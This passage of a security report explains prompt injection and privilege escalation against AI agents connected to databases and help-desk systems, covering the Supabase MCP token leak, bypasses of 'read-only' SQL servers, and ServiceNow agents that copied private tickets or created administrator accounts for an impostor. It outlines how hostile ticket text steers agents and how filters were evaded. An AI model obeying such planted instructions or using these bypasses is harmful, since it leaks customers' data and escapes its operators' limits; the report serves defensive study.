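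The agent was a confused deputy that let the customer benefit from access only the developer had. As in the Grok case, an identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the developer was logged in and allowed to read the tokens. No policy check tested whether a request to list tickets justified opening the token table.

Other database servers also request more rights than they seem to need. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined the public code of 254 MCP servers for SQL databases (SQL is a language for querying databases). They classified the operations in each server's code as reading, writing or administration, then compared them with the rights specified in its setup instructions. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of rights than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven servers explicitly requested full administrative rights, and 31 of those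 contained only operations that read or add rows.

The count leaves out queries that the server receives only at runtime. A server that runs whatever SQL a model writes may appear to need fewer rights than its users want it to have, so the 81.5% could be somewhat too high. But such a server is also the most useful to an attacker, because its code doesn't limit queries to a particular purpose.

### Removing each part of the lethal trifecta

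Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is at risk of this kind of theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Users often create this combination by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but Supabase's server supplied all three parts on its own: the token table, the ticket text, and the ability to write a reply.

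The developer could have limited the agent's access to private data by connecting it to a test database with invented records, or by giving it the support worker's role. With that role, the database would have blocked access to the token table whatever instructions the ticket contained, because the block didn't depend on the model.

Giving the agent only a support worker's access would not have protected customers from each other. A support worker has to read everyone's tickets, so a hostile message from Ana could still lead the agent to copy Ben's messages into Ana's ticket. To prevent that, the agent's access would have to be limited to one customer's rows while it works on that customer's ticket.

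**Untrusted content.** The instructions would never have reached the model if the agent had received only ticket numbers, dates and statuses, but the developer would then have learned little about what customers were writing. Removing all untrusted text from an app's database is also hard, since customers supply names, addresses and file names as well as messages.

Without write access, the agent could not have added the tokens to the ticket, so the theft General Analysis designed would have failed. The agent might still have read the tokens and shown them to the developer.

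Monitoring might also have helped. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that no normal support workflow would read the token table, so software could flag such a request as unusual. But an alert may come too late, because the whole attack needed only one read and one insert. Pomerium, which sells this kind of product, proposes a gateway between the agent and the database that would block the request unless a policy allowed it. The case supports that proposal, because the check has to run before the query.

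The developer of Tansive, an open-source program for running agents and their skills, replayed the attack against a defence of this kind and reported that the defence blocked it and recorded the attempt.

### Why read-only access can still leak

Read-only access stops an agent from leaking data by writing it to the database, but the agent often has other ways to send data out. Suppose the developer's agent has read-only access to the Supabase database but can post comments in a public issue tracker. An attacker could write a ticket that instructs the agent to read the tokens and post them there. The database would receive two ordinary reads and no insert, so read-only mode would not block the attack.

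*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes this as a theft across three systems. The agent takes instructions from one, takes data from another and sends the data out through a third. The attacker may have no access to the system that holds the data. An administrator who reviews each connection separately could approve all three without noticing the danger of combining them.

An agent can leak stolen text through skills that are not obviously meant for messaging. Willison lists web requests, images loaded from an outside address, and links that a user might click. A server may also offer its own reply function. Willison describes a similar attack on Atlassian's MCP server, in which a hostile support ticket led an agent to act with an employee's rights, and the stolen data could leave as a reply to that ticket.

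The system that Ma and colleagues built, also called MAP, gives a precise way to see what a read-only rule does and doesn't cover. They rank operations as read-only < write < administration. Let *C*(*m*) be the class of operation *m*, and *P*(*p*) the highest class that server *p* may use. The system lets an operation through only if

*C*(*m*) ≤ *P*(*p*)

With a read-only ceiling, the insert in the Supabase demonstration fails this test, but the read of the token table passes because reading tokens and reading tickets belong to the same class. Ma and colleagues rely on the database's policies to restrict access to particular tables, and service_role bypasses those policies. They also assume that the MCP server and the database run on the same machine, which limits the system's use for databases hosted by another company.

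Supabase acknowledges that "even in read-only mode, prompt injection remains the number one concern". The protection also depends on read-only mode working as intended, and on some database servers it has not.

### Supabase's mitigations and the complaint about disclosure

In July 2025, a Supabase engineer responded in a public discussion, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), that the company had made three changes in the preceding weeks. It now encouraged read-only mode in its documentation, wrapped query results in text that discouraged the model from following instructions inside them, and ran automated tests to check that the attack did not work on weaker models.

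According to the engineer, the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even on less capable models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer still called the changes mitigations and described prompt injection as generally unsolved. Supabase was also working on finer permissions and a model to detect injection attempts.

The engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws privately and had not answered its messages. Private reporting gives a company time to protect users before attackers learn of a flaw. Here, Supabase could have used that time to improve the server's warnings and documentation, but it could not have fixed the underlying problem with an update. Developers would still have had to change which databases and keys they gave their agents.

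Supabase's tests on weaker models are a sensible minimum, since a model that is easily misled should reveal weak warnings. They are less useful for predicting what a stronger model will do, because it may understand hidden text that a weaker one can't read, as Grok did when it decoded Morse code. The tests also used fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can reword a message that fails.

Later research suggests that this difference is large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that changed in response to the defence. Some of the defences marked part of the text for the model or repeated the user's task after the untrusted text. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the highest attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted), averaged across the defences, was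 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers could usually defeat defences that rely on prompts.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers before users received them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering would be harder in Supabase's case, because the researchers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. A Supabase filter would have to recognise any private record and inspect what the agent writes to the database as well as what it tells the developer.

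By September 2025 Supabase had similarly concluded that its own warnings had reduced the risk without eliminating it, and wrote that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice was never to connect agents directly to production data (the live data of real customers). It recommended test databases or anonymised copies instead.

### Reading tickets and running queries in separate contexts

Critics in the July discussion doubted that warnings could ever be enough. One likened the warnings to cleaning up a stranger's code and then running it with full trust. This critic proposed a design in which a model would read tickets in one context (the text it is given to work from) and run database queries in another, with ordinary code between the two enforcing fixed rules. Cursor had only one context, so the critic thought it was a mistake to connect it to a production database at all.

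In the support example, the context that reads Ana's ticket might be allowed to pass on only the ticket number, a category from a fixed list and an urgency from 1 to 3. Code would reject anything else before it reached the context that runs queries. That second context would receive "ticket 88, billing, 2" and look up the invoice. Ana's text could still cause the agent to choose the wrong category, but it couldn't send the second context a request for the token table.

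The design becomes weaker as more text passes between the contexts. A free-form summary from the reader may repeat Ana's instructions, and the second model may follow them. Query results can also contain text that customers wrote, so the second context needs protection from the database as well as from the ticket. The separation is therefore easier to maintain for routine work with a few known fields than for the open-ended questions that make a coding agent useful. Supabase has suggested CaMeL, a more formal version of the same idea, to developers who control the whole system, including the model.

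### The server's defaults in November 2026

Supabase now hosts an MCP server, which it did not do when it responded in September 2025, so it controls the defaults that many users get. Read-only mode is still optional. Supabase's developer notes recommend using it and limiting access to one project, but the server does neither unless the user sets it.

Willison observed in 2025 that the documentation's sample configuration had both limits switched on. In November 2026 the sample address in Supabase's documentation had neither, although a panel on the page let users add them. It did switch on nine groups of features. The three settings would have affected the demonstration differently:

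| Setting | Default | Effect on the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Off | Stops the insert but allows the agent to read the tokens |
| Limit to one project | Off, so all projects are accessible | None, if the tickets and tokens are in the same project |
| Feature groups | All supported groups except file storage | Stops the attack if the user turns off every group that can query tables, but the agent then can't read tickets either |

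Turning off the database group is not enough for the last of these, because agents can also run SQL through notebooks, which are saved collections of queries. Notebooks have their own feature group, which is on by default for hosted connections.

If the user's program supports it, the server can also prompt for confirmation before running SQL it classes as destructive. The demonstration would probably not have triggered this prompt, because it read tokens and added a message but deleted nothing. Separately, most programs that run agents prompt users to approve each action request, and Supabase advises keeping this on. A careful developer might then notice the request for the token table, though Supabase warns of approval fatigue and of requests that are partly off screen.

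Supabase has relaxed its advice on connecting agents to production data. In 2025 it said never to do so. Its current documentation allows a connection when the task requires production evidence, with read-only mode, a single project, fewer feature groups and the narrowest query that will do. It still describes the warnings around query results as "not foolproof".

None of the three settings limits an agent to particular tables within a project. Supabase offers a separate MCP server that connects an app's users through the app's ordinary web interface, where row-level security can apply to them. If an agent used that server with Ana's rights, a hostile message could get it to read any row Ana can see, but not Ben's messages or the token table.

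## Database servers whose read-only mode could be bypassed

Supabase leaves read-only mode off unless the user asks for it. Other developers advertise read-only access as a main feature of their database servers, or switch it on by default. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found ways to write through many of these servers. Although their code differed, most of the vulnerable servers relied only on their own handling of the query text to prevent writes. The database account they logged in with could still change or delete data, so an attacker who got past that handling could do the same.

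### SQL injection in a harmless lookup

Programs send commands to a database as text. Suppose the online shop has a page where support workers look up orders by surname, and the programmer built each command by pasting whatever the worker types between two quotation marks. For a customer called Lee, the database receives something like this, in SQL instead of English:

find orders where surname = 'Lee'

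This works until a worker types O'Brien. The database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name, so it takes the surname to be "O" and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. They aren't valid there, so the worker gets an error. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately enters text that ends the value early and continues with a command the database accepts.

A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command once, with a placeholder, and the program sends the value separately:

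- Command: find orders where surname = ?
- Value: O'Brien

The database parses the command before it uses the value, so it can only treat the value as a surname to compare with, whatever characters the value contains.

Placeholders work for values but not for the names of tables or columns. If workers can also choose how to sort the results, the program has to check their choice against a fixed list. In an example from PAIML's *SQL Safety and Injection Prevention*, a page from a programming course, users can sort customers only by ID, name, email address or creation date, and any other choice produces an error.

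### The reference SQLite server, June 2025

Anthropic published several reference servers to show developers how to build on the Model Context Protocol. One connected agents to SQLite, a small database system that keeps its data in a file. *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a flaw in this server that Trend Micro, a security company, reported to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. The server pasted input straight into the query text, as in the surname example.

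The main failure in Trend Micro's account is that the server did not separate values from commands at all, which is more basic than a faulty read-only check. Navigator's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, an unsigned article and a weaker source, says that the server advertised read-only queries, but Trend Micro does not discuss such a promise.

Trend Micro illustrates the danger with an invented support desk that screens new tickets for prompt injection while they are "pending" and then marks them "open". An attacker submits a ticket containing text that the database runs as part of a command, which creates a second ticket already marked "open". This second ticket skips the screening and contains instructions for the support agent. When the agent later processes the open tickets, it follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

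The attack on Supabase's server needed only an ordinary ticket. Here the attacker used SQL injection to get a prompt injection past a safeguard, so a flaw in the database code also weakened the model's protection.

Anthropic had archived the server's code on 29 May 2025, about two weeks before the report, and had always labelled it as unsuitable for production. It told Trend Micro that the flaw was out of scope, and no patch was planned. According to Trend Micro, developers had already forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times. That figure doesn't show how many people ran the server, but Trend Micro thinks many copies were probably in production.

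Trend Micro advises anyone with a copy to switch to parameterised queries, and offers a quick patch that accepts a query and a separate list of values. The patch also refuses any query that contains a semicolon, which separates one SQL command from the next. It is a useful stopgap, but the agent still supplies both the query and the values. Separating them works only if the agent puts the customer's words in the list.

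### The reference Postgres server, August 2025

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL was supposed to provide read-only access. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (21 August 2025) explains how this restriction could be bypassed.

The server started a read-only transaction in PostgreSQL, ran the agent's query without inspecting it, and then closed the transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that a database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks writes during a read-only one. This should have been stronger protection than checking the query's text, because the database itself enforced the restriction.

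However, the server accepted several statements in one request, including the statement that ends a transaction. An agent could therefore end the read-only transaction and run further statements outside it, with all the rights of the server's account. In Datadog's demonstration, such a request deleted every table in a test database. Datadog suggests that a member of the public could do the same by giving a company's chatbot a plausible reason to run the statements.

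The patched server uses a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single SQL command. It also discards its database connection after each request.

The second change matters because the old server reused connections. Datadog showed that an attacker could set a connection's time limit to one millisecond, causing almost every query sent over it to fail, including other users' queries, until the server replaced the connection. An account without write access could still do this, because changing the time limit doesn't alter any data. Datadog strongly recommends using a restricted account, but found that least privilege alone did not prevent this attack.

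The fix took a long time to reach users:

- 19 November 2024: Anthropic releases the server with the flaw in it.
- 27 November 2024: a security researcher reports the flaw, unknown to Datadog.
- 1 April 2025: a Datadog engineer reports it again and supplies a patch.
- 9 April 2025: Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, receives the patch and releases it the same day.
- 29 May 2025: Anthropic corrects its source code and archives the project, but does not publish a corrected package.

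In August 2025 the uncorrected package still had 21,000 downloads a week on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and about 1,000 on Docker Hub. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there were probably fewer users than downloads. Anyone who installed it from npm still got the flaw, three months after Anthropic had fixed it in the source code.

### Hildebrand's tests of 14 and then 19 servers

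In July 2026 Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent security researcher, published a series on SQL servers for agents. According to *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), Hildebrand reported ways to bypass read-only mode in 14 of them. The details of this second-hand account deserve some caution because Vivek founded Draxlr, which sells a hosted alternative, and misdates Datadog's study to April 2026.

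Vivek groups the failures into three kinds:

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The list of forbidden commands was incomplete | The server blocked the obvious commands for writing but missed one that could change a database user's password |
| The server misjudged the structure of the query | It approved a query that began as a read and went on to do something else |
| The server pasted values into commands | A value supplied by the agent became part of the command, as in the SQLite case |

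On PostgreSQL, at least one combination of flaws let an attacker run code on the machine that hosted the database. This privilege escalation extends beyond the database, because the code might reach other files and programs on the machine.

The official server for MariaDB, another database system, was among the 14. Its GitHub page lists "safe, read-only SQL queries" among its functions. A company that makes a database presumably knows its query language well, so the failure suggests that the checking is hard, not just that some developers were inexperienced. Vivek does not say which of the 14 servers have since been fixed.

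Hildebrand (2026) later reported a higher count in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a talk from 24 September 2026. According to the talk's German summary, Hildebrand examined 19 servers described as read-only and found flaws in 18, each within 30 minutes. The 18 probably include the earlier 14. Hildebrand looked only at servers that claimed to be read-only, so the figure is not an estimate for all database servers. The time is perhaps more telling than the count, since many attackers could find a flaw that takes one person half an hour to find. In the summary's example, someone uses a shop's advice chatbot to change product prices or other users' passwords.

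Other researchers found the same kinds of mistake:

- OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a server that decided whether a query was a read by looking at how it began.
- Akamai, which sells security services, found that the server for Apache Doris, a database for data analysis, validated only the first part of a query and left one value unchecked.
- ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a skill documented as read-only. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, found that it searched the text for forbidden terms and then ran the original text over a connection that allowed several statements. Version 4.0.9 fixed the flaw.

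### AWS's bulletins, September 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes free servers that connect agents to PostgreSQL and MySQL. Within a week, it issued three bulletins about them, each concerning a check on the query text.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), from 4 September, describes an incomplete list of disallowed inputs in the PostgreSQL server, which meant a crafted query could change data despite the read-only limit. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), from 9 September, describes a more serious flaw. In the server's default read-only mode, a crafted query could run operating system commands on the machine hosting the database. This was possible only if the customer ran that machine and had connected the server with an account allowed to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

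Both bulletins say the attacker may be "unauthenticated", meaning that no login is needed. The attacker only has to place the hostile query in content that the server processes while a legitimate user is working. The server is then a confused deputy, because it runs the attacker's query over the user's connection.

The third bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), covers the MySQL server, whose read-only check could miss a forbidden statement if the query contained certain comments. AWS fixed this in version 1.0.23. The bulletin calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that "the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user".

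That is a much weaker promise than the name "read-only mode" suggests, but it is an accurate description of what a text check can offer. For PostgreSQL, AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal rights "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever query arrives. The advice has three parts:

1. Never connect the server with an administrator's account. Such accounts ignore row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other people's sessions.
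2. For reading, grant only the right to connect and to read the necessary parts of the database, and make read-only transactions the rule for that account.
3. For writing, grant only the specific rights to add, change or delete rows, and only in the tables that need them.

The benefit is easy to state with two sets. Let *F* be the operations that the server's filter lets through, and *R* the operations that the account's rights allow. The agent can carry out only operations that are in both:

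*F* ∩ *R*

If the filter fails completely, the agent can do anything its database account permits. An administrator's account may let it run programs on the machine, as in the second bulletin, while an account set up only to read orders allows little else. The account's rights therefore limit how much harm a failed filter can cause, and Ma and colleagues found that setup instructions often call for more rights than the server's code appears to use.

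### When the agent writes the whole query

A parameterised query depends on a programmer writing the command in advance and someone less trusted supplying only a value. If a skill accepts any SQL, the agent writes both the command and the value.

Suppose a manager at the shop asks which customers returned more than one lamp this spring. No programmer prepared a command for that question, so the agent writes one. It can put the word "lamp" in a placeholder, which protects against accidents like O'Brien's apostrophe. But an agent that has read a ticket containing malicious instructions may write a different command, as in the Supabase demonstration, and placeholders don't prevent that.

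The repaired Postgres server uses a prepared statement with an empty list of values, because the agent's text is the entire command. The repair limits the agent to one statement inside a read-only transaction, but it doesn't restrict which tables that statement may read.

Datadog Security Labs observes that letting users supply any SQL they like would itself count as SQL injection in an ordinary application, and that the obvious fix would be to let them control only some parts of a fixed query. It adds that agents often need more open-ended skills, so the business case for agents conflicts with the usual security measure. A developer has to decide how much of that freedom the work needs.

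### Three designs compared

| Design | What it permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free queries under a restricted account | Any question about the data the account can read | Someone must set up and maintain the rights, and a misled agent can still read and leak everything within them |
| Parsed and filtered queries | Any query the filter recognises as safe | The filter needs constant upkeep and refuses some harmless queries, and a gap in it exposes all the account's rights |
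| Prepared query templates | Only the lookups and changes that developers have prepared | Developers must write each template, and unusual questions go unanswered |

One design lets the agent write any query but runs it under a database account with restricted permissions. Giving the Supabase agent a support worker's role would have been an example. *Security and guardrails*, the database company Exasol's documentation for its own server, says that the database user's permissions determine what the assistant can do.

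Vivek calls such an account the only layer that fails safe, and says that it can't change data, whatever SQL it receives. This is nearly right, but PostgreSQL lets administrators create functions that run with their owner's rights, and by default every account may call a new function. An account that can only read tables might therefore change data through a function someone wrote for another purpose, so an administrator has to review functions as well as tables. SQLite has no user accounts, so the closest equivalent is to open the database file in a mode that forbids writing.

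A restricted account, like the support worker's role, doesn't protect customers from each other if the agent uses it for all of them. Row-level security can protect them if the database knows which customer the agent is serving. Vivek recommends that the server take the customer's identity from the login and attach it to the transaction that runs the query. The agent should never supply the identity, because a hostile message could get it to enter another customer's name. The identity must also expire with the transaction. Otherwise the next customer to use the same connection may inherit it, as other users inherited the changed time limit in Datadog's demonstration.

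**Parsed and filtered queries.** A simple filter searches the query for forbidden words. A better one uses a parser to work out the query's grammatical structure and accepts only a single read-only statement. Vivek recommends a parser as the second layer of protection, with the restricted account as the first.

Lists of permitted elements are generally safer than lists of forbidden ones because they block anything the developer forgot to include, but they can still fail. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for PostgreSQL, had a restricted mode that combined read-only transactions with a list of permitted elements. Its documentation presented this mode as the safe way to connect an agent. Callahan reports in Forkast News that incomplete validation made it possible to bypass the whole mode. The flaw, CVE-2026-85620, received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

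A filter has to interpret every query exactly as the database will, which is difficult because database languages are large and change with new versions. A command that looks like a read may also call a function that does something else. An attacker needs to find only one query that the filter and the database interpret differently.

Filters are still useful because they can stop a bad request before it reaches the database, limit the number of rows returned, and leave a record for whoever monitors the system. A run of refused queries from one user may be the first sign of an attack.

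With **prepared query templates**, the developer writes the commands and the agent chooses among them. The shop might offer a "find order" skill that takes an order number, adds the customer's identity from the login, and returns the date and amount. Parameterised queries work fully again because the agent supplies only values. *What a good database MCP server gets right*, an article from DBConvert, which sells database software, argues that nobody can constrain, precisely describe or audit a skill that can do anything, while each narrow skill has a known purpose and a predictable result.

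Fixed forms don't cover every case. Levelbrook's *The Support Tool That Replaced Itself* (2026) describes a business software company with about 20 support workers. Its administration page, built from fixed forms, handled the predictable 60% of cases. The rest needed more flexible work, such as moving three linked records after the wrong company had signed a contract. Support workers passed these cases to engineers, who changed the live database during a video call. Each case took 5 to 15 minutes.

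The company replaced this with an MCP server that offers skills named after what the worker wants to do, each with its own permission. An agent can combine several narrow skills to handle an unusual case, which a fixed form can't do, so 60% is probably too low an estimate of what templates can cover. The figure also comes from only one company, and Levelbrook doesn't explain how it was calculated.

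These designs can be combined. For a support agent that reads strangers' messages, query templates under a restricted account seem the best choice, because most of its lookups are routine and it will eventually receive hostile text. An analyst exploring sales figures needs free-form queries, which would be much safer under a restricted account on a copy of the data without customers' details. A filter can add protection to either setup, but the cases above give little reason to rely on a filter alone.

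### Why prompt injection lacks an equivalent remedy

The similar names suggest that prompt injection might eventually have a fix like parameterised queries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument against this on 8 December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writes as the centre's technical director for platforms research. The argument runs as follows:

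1. In a database, instructions and data are different things. The database carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
2. A parameterised query enforces that difference, so the database can never treat the value as an instruction.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next.
4. Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking some text as data, only adds the distinction on top of a system that lacks it.
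5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow the instruction even though the system supplied the CV only for assessment. A programmer can mark where the CV begins and ends, but the model still has to interpret the marks.

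The conclusion is cautious ("may never") and applies to the model itself. Software around the model can still separate some instructions from data. Query templates do this by letting the agent supply only values. The NCSC article likewise advises developers to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix the flaw in an ordinary confused deputy, but developers should plan for a model to remain confusable.

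David C proposes planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every skill the agent can use. This assumption helps in comparing the three designs. With free-form queries under a restricted account, the attacker could read every table open to that account. With a filter in front of an administrator's account, they could do whatever the filter fails to block. With the "find order" template, they could look up the orders of the customer whose login the server is using.

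The same article gives a simple rule for choosing an agent's rights, which it credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its rights should drop to those of that party. An agent reading Ana's ticket would then have only Ana's rights, even if an engineer had started it. The rule is strict, since an agent would have almost no rights while reading email from unknown senders. According to the article, the remaining risk will be too high for some systems, and these may not be a good use for language models.

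SQL injection also shows how long a known remedy can take to spread. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. The NCSC fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection. The SQLite flaw supports that concern, because the server's developers left out a protection that, as Trend Micro notes, OWASP had put first in its advice for more than ten years.

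## ServiceNow's assistants: acting with another user's rights

A database server usually logs in with one account, so an administrator can limit the damage by restricting that account. Deciding what rights an agent should have is harder in a company where people with different rights use the same agents. ServiceNow sells software for help desks, staff requests and other internal company work. By default, its Now Assist agents act with the rights of whoever starts them.

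In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found two ways to exploit another person's rights through these agents. AppOmni has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in the first case and fixed the flaw in the second.

### A ticket that brought in a second agent

The first case, published by AppOmni in November 2025, was a test with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and summarised help desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records in the ticket tables. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

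That user filed a ticket with hostile instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent took on the task in the description. ServiceNow's software then found the second agent, which copied the contents of a private ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket.

| Step | Who wrote the text behind it | Who started the agent | Whose rights applied | Which agent acted |
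|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the ticket | Low-privileged user | Nobody | Low-privileged user's | None |
| Summarising the ticket | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator's | Ticket agent |
| Copying the private ticket | Low-privileged user | Administrator | Administrator's | Record agent |
| Reading the copy | Nobody | Nobody | Low-privileged user's | None |

The third row contains two kinds of privilege escalation. One is between users, because the low-privileged user's text took effect with the administrator's rights. The other is between agents, because an agent meant for summaries was able to use another agent's editing skill. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

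In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records where the system could send email. AppOmni notes that the possible damage depends on the skills of all the agents that can call one another. A company that reviews only the ticket agent would therefore underestimate the risk.

The problem also occurs outside ServiceNow. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test on AIOS, a research platform for running agents, in which an untrusted search agent sent a message to every other agent. A smart lock agent responded by unlocking the front door, which the search agent had no skill to do. The researchers found that indirect prompt injection could also trigger this kind of attack, so the first agent need not be malicious. In the Grok case, one agent's public reply was enough to make another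 agent act.

### The defaults and ServiceNow's position

Three conditions had to hold before one Now Assist agent could find another, and AppOmni found that all three held by default:

- The language model had to support discovery. Both models that customers could choose did.
- The agents had to be in the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a customer deployed to the same assistant.
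- The second agent had to be marked "discoverable". ServiceNow marked agents this way when customers published them.

AppOmni says the attack works only if the skills run in autonomous mode, where they act without waiting for approval. In supervised mode, a person has to approve an action before the skill carries it out. A separate setting can make a whole workflow autonomous even if some of its skills are supposed to be supervised, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists this setting as off by default.

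ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly but didn't change the behaviour itself, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025).

ServiceNow's position is partly right. Agents are supposed to pass work to one another, and the record agent used the administrator's rights as the rules specified. A customer could also have prevented the attack by putting the two agents in separate teams, by making the record agent undiscoverable, or by supervising its skills. AppOmni likewise attributes the attack to configuration.

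ServiceNow's default settings connected agents without anyone choosing to do so. An administrator who published one agent for summaries and another for editing records might reasonably have thought of them as separate tools. Clearer documentation helps only the administrators who read it. If ServiceNow had put each agent in its own team by default, customers would have had to choose which agents could work together.

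Even the newer documentation could be clearer about this. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, explains that a discoverable agent runs when it matches something a user has typed. The explanation doesn't mention requests from other agents, which made the setting dangerous in Costello's test.

ServiceNow has since tightened a different default. According to its *Implement access control in AI agents* (September 2026), newly activated systems block access to any agent until the customer specifies who may use it. Customers who upgrade an older system have to opt in to this default. The change is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped the first attack, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents. ServiceNow warns that these access lists control who can start an agent, not what the agent can do afterwards.

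Another ServiceNow control, role filtering, limits an agent to the roles that its builder has listed and that the user who started it also has. If the record agent had been limited to ticket work, it couldn't have made anyone an administrator. It could probably still have copied one ticket into another, since people who work on tickets usually need to read and edit all of them.

Costello's tests are evidence that the attack was possible, but not that anyone was attacked this way. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists the work as risk research rather than as an incident.

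### An outsider taken for an administrator

The second case began with a flaw that let someone with no ServiceNow account impersonate an employee. Costello named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). ServiceNow received the report on 23 October 2025 and fixed the systems it hosts by 30 October. It disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Companies can let employees talk to ServiceNow's assistant from other programs, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow then has to verify that each message came through an approved connection and identify the employee who wrote it. It can check the connection with a stored secret and match the employee to an account through account linking.

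According to AppOmni, some new connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents failed on both points. They used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the assistant at any company where the connections were active. They also linked a sender to an account by email address alone. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore give the assistant instructions as that administrator, without a password or a second login step.

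AppOmni considers the impersonation fairly limited without AI agents. The outsider could have sent a message to human support staff in an employee's name, but would not have received the reply.

Agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found that the same interface could start any active agent the impersonated person was allowed to use, even if the company had never deployed it to a chat channel. One example agent, which ServiceNow supplied to every customer of the application, could create records in any table. User accounts and their roles are records, so Costello could create an administrator account and log in with it.

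The skill that created records was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for approval, but it asked the impostor it was talking to. AppOmni had recommended supervised mode against the first attack, where the real administrator would have received the request. Supervised mode can protect against this second attack only if the system also verifies the identity of the person giving approval.

### Why this was an authentication failure

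ServiceNow's authentication, the step that establishes who someone is, failed before the model read any instructions. The outsider's message arrived through the channel for user requests, under the name of a user who was allowed to make them, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have treated it as legitimate and followed it.

In the first case, by contrast, ServiceNow identified both users correctly. The low-privileged user wrote the ticket, and the administrator started the agent. A stronger login would not have helped, because the agent treated the ticket's text as part of the administrator's request.

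Databases of software flaws classify the second case differently. ServiceNow's entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), puts it under "execution with unnecessary privileges", while Cybersecurity Help's *#VU121325 Improper authentication in Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API* (2026) puts it under improper authentication. Improper authentication better describes how the outsider got in. ServiceNow's label helps explain why the outsider could then do so much, since an example agent could create records in every table but had little need to.

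As an immediate fix, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful example agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the updates themselves.

AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because customers may have built similar connections or agents. It recommends requiring a second login step whenever a connection links someone to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation. It also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use, since even an undeployed agent could be attacked.

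ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. But an attack could have been hard for a customer to notice. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, Costello said that an investigator can't tell from the conversation logs whether someone impersonated the user. The investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar internet address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address.

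### Three answers to whose rights should apply

A system that can identify everyone still needs a rule for whose rights an agent should use. In ServiceNow, an agent can run as a "dynamic user", with the rights of whoever started it, or as an "AI user", a separate identity with its own fixed rights.

As a third answer, *Conflux* (2026), a paper on privilege escalation in agents, proposes that an agent should have only the rights shared by everyone whose text influenced the request.

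Let *R*(*p*) be the set of actions that a person or program *p* may take. Let *u* be the user who started the agent, *g* the agent's own identity, and *I* the set of everyone whose text influenced the action request. The three rules allow an action *a* under these conditions:

- Requesting user's rights: *a* is in *R*(*u*)
- Separate agent identity: *a* is in *R*(*g*)
- Shared rights: *a* is in *R*(*p*) for every *p* in *I*

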